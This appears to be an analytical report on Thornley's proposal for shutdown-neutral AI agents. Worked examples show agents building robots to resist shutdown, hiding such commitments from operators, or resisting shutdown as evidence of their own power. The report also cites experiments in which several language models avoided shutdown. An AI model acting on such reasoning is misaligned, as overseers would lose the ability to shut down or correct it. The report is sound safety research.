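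Such a person might be reckless, and Thornley accepts that the agent will be too. In his example, the agent can work for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing is better by $1 whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. They can repeat this as often as necessary because the agent doesn't resist.

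### A robot that resists shutdown after good news

The agent ignores how likely each length is, but its actions can still change which results come with which length. Thornley acknowledges that this lets Neutrality+ agents manage the news, and adapts an example from the 2015 paper.

The agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and a coin toss gives it good or bad news about what happens next. After bad news, it earns nothing at timestep 3 and shuts down at timestep 4. After good news, it will probably have to shut down at timestep 3, but if it doesn't, it earns $3 before shutting down at timestep 4. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. The paper calls the good result tails when it sets up the example and heads when it introduces the robot, but the probabilities show that the robot acts after good news.

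| | Total earned | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, shutdown at timestep 4 | $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Good news, shutdown at timestep 3 | $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Good news, shutdown at timestep 4 | $5 | 10% | 40% |

If shutdown comes at timestep 3, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it comes at timestep 4, the average without the robot is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5}{0.6} = 2.50$$

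and with the robot it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 5}{0.9} = 3.33$$

When the agent runs until timestep 4, the robot doesn't change what the agent earns after either good or bad news. It only raises the share of these runs in which the news is good from 17% to 44%.

If the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it, because building it is equally good given the shorter length and better given the longer one. If the robot costs a cent, building it leaves the agent a cent worse off given the shorter length and about 82 cents better off given the longer one, so Neutrality neither requires nor forbids it. Neutrality+ still favours building it, although the agent is then paying a cent to cut its chance of early shutdown from 40% to 10%. This is paying to shift probability between lengths in the everyday sense, but not by Thornley's exact definition, which requires the option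 to be worse given one length and no better given the other.

Causal decision theory doesn't remove the incentive here, just as it didn't for the conditional payment in section 3. Thornley notes that the agent only has to consider what it would get given each length, and never has to treat its own choice as evidence.

### A robot that brings shutdown forward after bad news

This first robot also raises the agent's average earnings over all cases from $2.30 to $3.20, so an agent that only maximised the user's expected balance would build it too. This report adds a mirror-image case, not found in Thornley's paper, that separates the two motives.

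In another case, the coin and the earnings are the same, but the robot acts after bad news. With probability 0.8, the robot brings the agent's shutdown forward from timestep 4 to timestep 3. After bad news, the agent earns nothing at timestep 3 anyway, so the robot doesn't change the agent's earnings.

| | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at timestep 3 | 40% | 80% |
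| Average earned, given shutdown at timestep 3 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average earned, given shutdown at timestep 4 | $2.50 | **$3.50** |
| Average earned over all cases | $2.30 | $2.30 |

The average given shutdown at timestep 4 is now (0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.2 = 3.50, because the robot has removed most of the bad-news cases from that group. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent to the robot and would pay nothing for it. A neutral agent must build it if it is free, and a neutral+ agent that weights both lengths equally will pay up to 50 cents. The neutral+ agent would therefore reduce the user's average balance to $1.80 to double its own chance of early shutdown.

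Unlike an agent with the conditional payment, the neutral+ agent counts both cases, so it sometimes loses value by moving bad results into the shorter lives. It loses nothing in the mirror example, because the bad news affects only timestep 3. In the original example with the coin and arm, the result is worth 10 or 0 whenever shutdown comes. If we ignore rare presses for other reasons, using the arm makes longer lives worth 10 and shorter ones 0, compared with 5 each without it. With equal weights, the agent gains nothing by using the arm. But a designer who wants the agent to make long-term plans will have it treat early shutdown as unlikely. If the longer lives have 99% of the weight, using the arm scores 9.9, compared with 5 for watching, so the agent would give up as much as 4.9 in value to use the arm.

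### Whether the agent needs a device

Thornley expects managing the news to cause little trouble in practice. He first points out that the agent has to commit before it gets the news. If it couldn't build the robot and then learned that the news was good, it would have the following options:

| | Don't interfere | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 80%, earns $1 | 20%, earns $0 |
| Late shutdown | 20%, earns $4 | 80%, earns $3 |
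| Expected earnings | $1.60 | $2.40 |

Not interfering leaves the agent $1 better off no matter when it is shut down, so it lets people shut it down. Once the coin has landed, the neutral agent no longer cares what its robot does, whereas the agent with the arm still wants the arm to press the button after tails. The neutral agent would switch off its robot to save a cent. The operators could therefore offer it a small reward to cancel its earlier commitments, provided it had left itself able to cancel them.

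This is a real limit on the behaviour, but it depends on what counts as a commitment.

An agent that can write software can make a conditional commitment by scheduling a script that does one thing if a price rises and another if it falls. Thornley argues elsewhere in the paper that a neutral agent would find it hard to make capable copies of itself that aren't neutral, but a script or a simple robot doesn't have to be a copy.

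Resolute choice causes a deeper problem. Thornley relies on it to explain why the agent won't complete its preferences, but an agent that can make a plan and stick to it doesn't need a robot. Before the toss, it could plan to resist shutdown after good news, then carry out the plan even though it no longer prefers to. Thornley would have to train the agent to stick to plans that protect it from bad trades but drop plans to resist shutdown. That may be possible, but his argument here doesn't account for it.

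The conflict between the agent's choices before and after the news also violates a standard axiom called Independence. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one option to another must still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third option. Thornley gives an example in which the agent prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it. When he mixes each option equally with a life that earns $1 and then nothing, average earnings given late shutdown are about $1.83 if the agent allows shutdown and $2.78 if it resists, so its preference reverses. He concedes that such an agent might rewrite its preferences to avoid exploitation, and might then resist shutdown. He expects rewriting to be difficult and to take considerable resources, and his other replies about the robot also apply to it.

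### Whether costs deter it

In Thornley's more realistic version, building the robot costs $1 at the first timestep, which lowers the agent's total in every case. Building it then scores 1 + 2.33 = 3.33 under Neutrality+, while not building it scores 2 + 2.50 = 4.50, so the agent doesn't build it. He concludes that people can discourage such commitments by making them expensive.

The most the agent will pay for the robot rises in proportion to the prize that good news would bring, and any higher cost deters it. With equal weights, the limit is about 42 cents for a prize of $3, $1 for a prize of $7.20, and $417 for a prize of $3,000. These limits nearly double if the designer gives 99% of the weight to the longer life. Raising costs should therefore work for routine jobs and work least well when an agent could gain a great deal.

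### Whether the agent would act in the open

A neutral agent won't pay for secrecy that only protects it from shutdown. Suppose it can build the robot openly for 10 cents or secretly for 20, and that building it openly brings a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. No matter when it is shut down, the agent is 10 cents better off if it built the robot openly, so it builds openly. Thornley infers that the cheapest way to commit will usually be obvious to people, who can then shut the agent down.

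This is his best reply, because it follows from the same feature that makes the agent neutral. But it assumes that people respond by shutting the agent down. If they instead dismantle the robot and let the agent carry on, which might seem more measured, discovery makes the longer life worse. If the robot is open and people always dismantle it, the average given late shutdown stays at $2.50. Hiding the robot raises that average to $3.33, so with equal weights the agent would pay up to 42 cents to hide it. Operators who want to keep the agent honest should therefore shut it down whenever they catch it making such a commitment.

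Secrecy might also happen to be cheap. An agent that runs thousands of scripts doesn't have to hide one that nobody reads.

### Whether the likely commitments are benign

Thornley argues that if commitments take few resources and are hard to notice, the agent will probably arrange to shut itself down immediately after all but the best news. The agent's longer lives would then contain only the best results, so it would gain little more by also resisting shutdown after the best news. Even if it did resist, it would do so only as often as the best news came.

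The example supports this if the agent can shut itself down reliably. The next table combines the resisting robot with a device that makes shutdown happen earlier after bad news.

| Chance that the device works after bad news | Late-shutdown average with the device alone | With the resisting robot as well | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | $2.50 | $3.33 | $0.83 |
| 80% | $3.50 | $4.40 | $0.90 |
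| 95% | $4.40 | $4.82 | $0.42 |
| 99% | $4.86 | $4.96 | $0.11 |

At 99%, resisting adds only 11 cents, so a small cost would make resisting not worthwhile. At 80%, it adds slightly more than it would without the device, so an agent with a mediocre way to shut itself down still has a good reason to resist.

Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so the device has to send that signal. If only people can send it, the agent has to get them to, perhaps by alarming them.

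The word "benign" also applies only to the danger that the agent will resist shutdown. If the longer life has 99% of the weight, an agent with a perfect device would still give up a guaranteed 50 for the one-in-a-thousand chance of 100, because it scores that gamble at about 99. People can retrain the agent after such a loss, as they could after a theft, but only if they can recover from the loss.

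### Surviving as evidence of the agent's own power

Neutrality can also fail to prevent resistance when the agent has no device. In another of Thornley's examples, the paperclip agent treats surviving a shutdown attempt as a sign that it is powerful. If it resists and keeps running, it expects 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2. Resisting is still worse by 1 if shutdown comes early, but it is better by 7 if shutdown comes late, so Neutrality no longer settles the choice. With equal weights, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

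Here is an example of how this could happen, with numbers that are not Thornley's. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong, and make 10 paperclips, or weak, and make 2. If it does nothing and people happen to leave it running, it learns nothing about its strength and expects to make 6. A strong agent that resists shutdown survives 99% of the time, and a weak one 1%. So if the agent resists and survives, it will be 99% confident that it is strong, and will expect to make 9.92. Resisting doesn't make it stronger. As with the robot, the agent's action changes what its survival indicates, though here the connection comes from its own abilities rather than a device.

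*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a related effect in a formal model of a very general learning agent. If such an agent survives when it might have died, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe.

One of Thornley's four reasons to expect little trouble is that surviving without having resisted is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. He expects this to matter more, since the agent will probably be less sure about people than about its own power. That is a guess, and a new system that nobody has tested much could be less sure about its own power.

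His second reason is that surviving after very little resistance is even stronger evidence of power, so the agent will resist as feebly as it can. In his example, an agent that resists feebly expects 11 paperclips if it survives, but its chance of surviving rises only from 10% to 10.01%. This argument works if feeble resistance almost always fails. Suppose instead that it succeeds half the time for a strong agent and once in a thousand times for a weak one. The agent above would still choose it, because surviving would make it 99.8% confident that it was strong, and it would survive about 25% of the time. His reply is therefore least reassuring for agents that may really be powerful.

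He also expects the problem to fade as the agent learns more about itself, because an agent that already knows its strength learns nothing from surviving. Finally, people can make resistance less attractive by training the agent to dislike resisting, even if the dislike is weak and patchy, or by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist. Both measures make resistance worse for the agent no matter when shutdown comes, which is the kind of disadvantage that matters under Neutrality.

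### How serious the shutdown results are

Thorstad argues that the theorems are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could also change what an agent does, because it gives the agent information: the people making it may have seen a disaster coming. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also treat tampering with a shutdown button before a request differently from tampering with it afterwards, which conflicts with the sixth assumption of Thornley's first theorem. Predicting a catastrophe from the theorem requires assuming that the agent badly misunderstands what people want or largely doesn't care, even when they tell it emphatically.

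Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence gives only weak support to fears of catastrophe. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The evidence covers a single harmless task, so it is equally weak support for the view that later or more capable systems will comply.

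Thorstad doesn't discuss managing the news, but his argument is relevant to it. If the agent would infer from a press after good news that the news was worse than it seemed, the agent has less to gain from a robot that blocks the press. But an agent that cares only about paperclips would learn nothing relevant from people's alarm, and Thornley designed his proposal to cover agents with bad goals.

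Thorstad also objects to what he calls a safety tax, the performance an agent gives up in return for safety. He compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they would be better off not paying whether or not they are going to jail. Thornley anticipates this objection. The reasoning fails for the tax dodger because they would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thorstad can accept this and still object that a useful agent ought to prefer a longer life when it can do more good with it. In the example of work and theft, neutrality costs the user $97 on average, which supports his objection.

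### What the training experiments measured

Thornley proposes training for POST by lowering an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to choose at random. He reports that he and his co-authors found this worked well for simple agents.

Thorstad describes a later set of experiments by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, published in 2026. Their agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that extends the game. The researchers gave each agent two scores. The first, also called Neutrality, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

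$$-\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

With two lengths, the first score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The second score, Usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects given each length with the highest expected total for any policy in that time, then averages the results, weighting each length by how often it occurs. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

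Thorstad objects that an agent can have a perfect Usefulness score and still collect few coins. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers a hundred, a perfectly neutral agent picks the short game half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects a hundred. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

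The experiments support the first step in Thornley's argument, that training can produce agents that choose at random between trajectory lengths. The Neutrality score doesn't measure whether an agent meets the condition also called Neutrality, which requires that it not give anything up to change its chance of shutdown. None of the experiments that Thornley or Thorstad describes tested whether agents manage the news.

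In a game with a coin toss, the Usefulness score could even favour an agent that builds the robot. Suppose that, for each trajectory length, the score compares the agent's average with the highest average that any available policy could reach. In the mirror example, an agent that doesn't build the robot earns the maximum when shutdown comes early, but only 2.50/3.50 of it when shutdown comes late, so it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.83. An agent that builds the robot scores 1, although the user's average balance is $2.30 in both cases.
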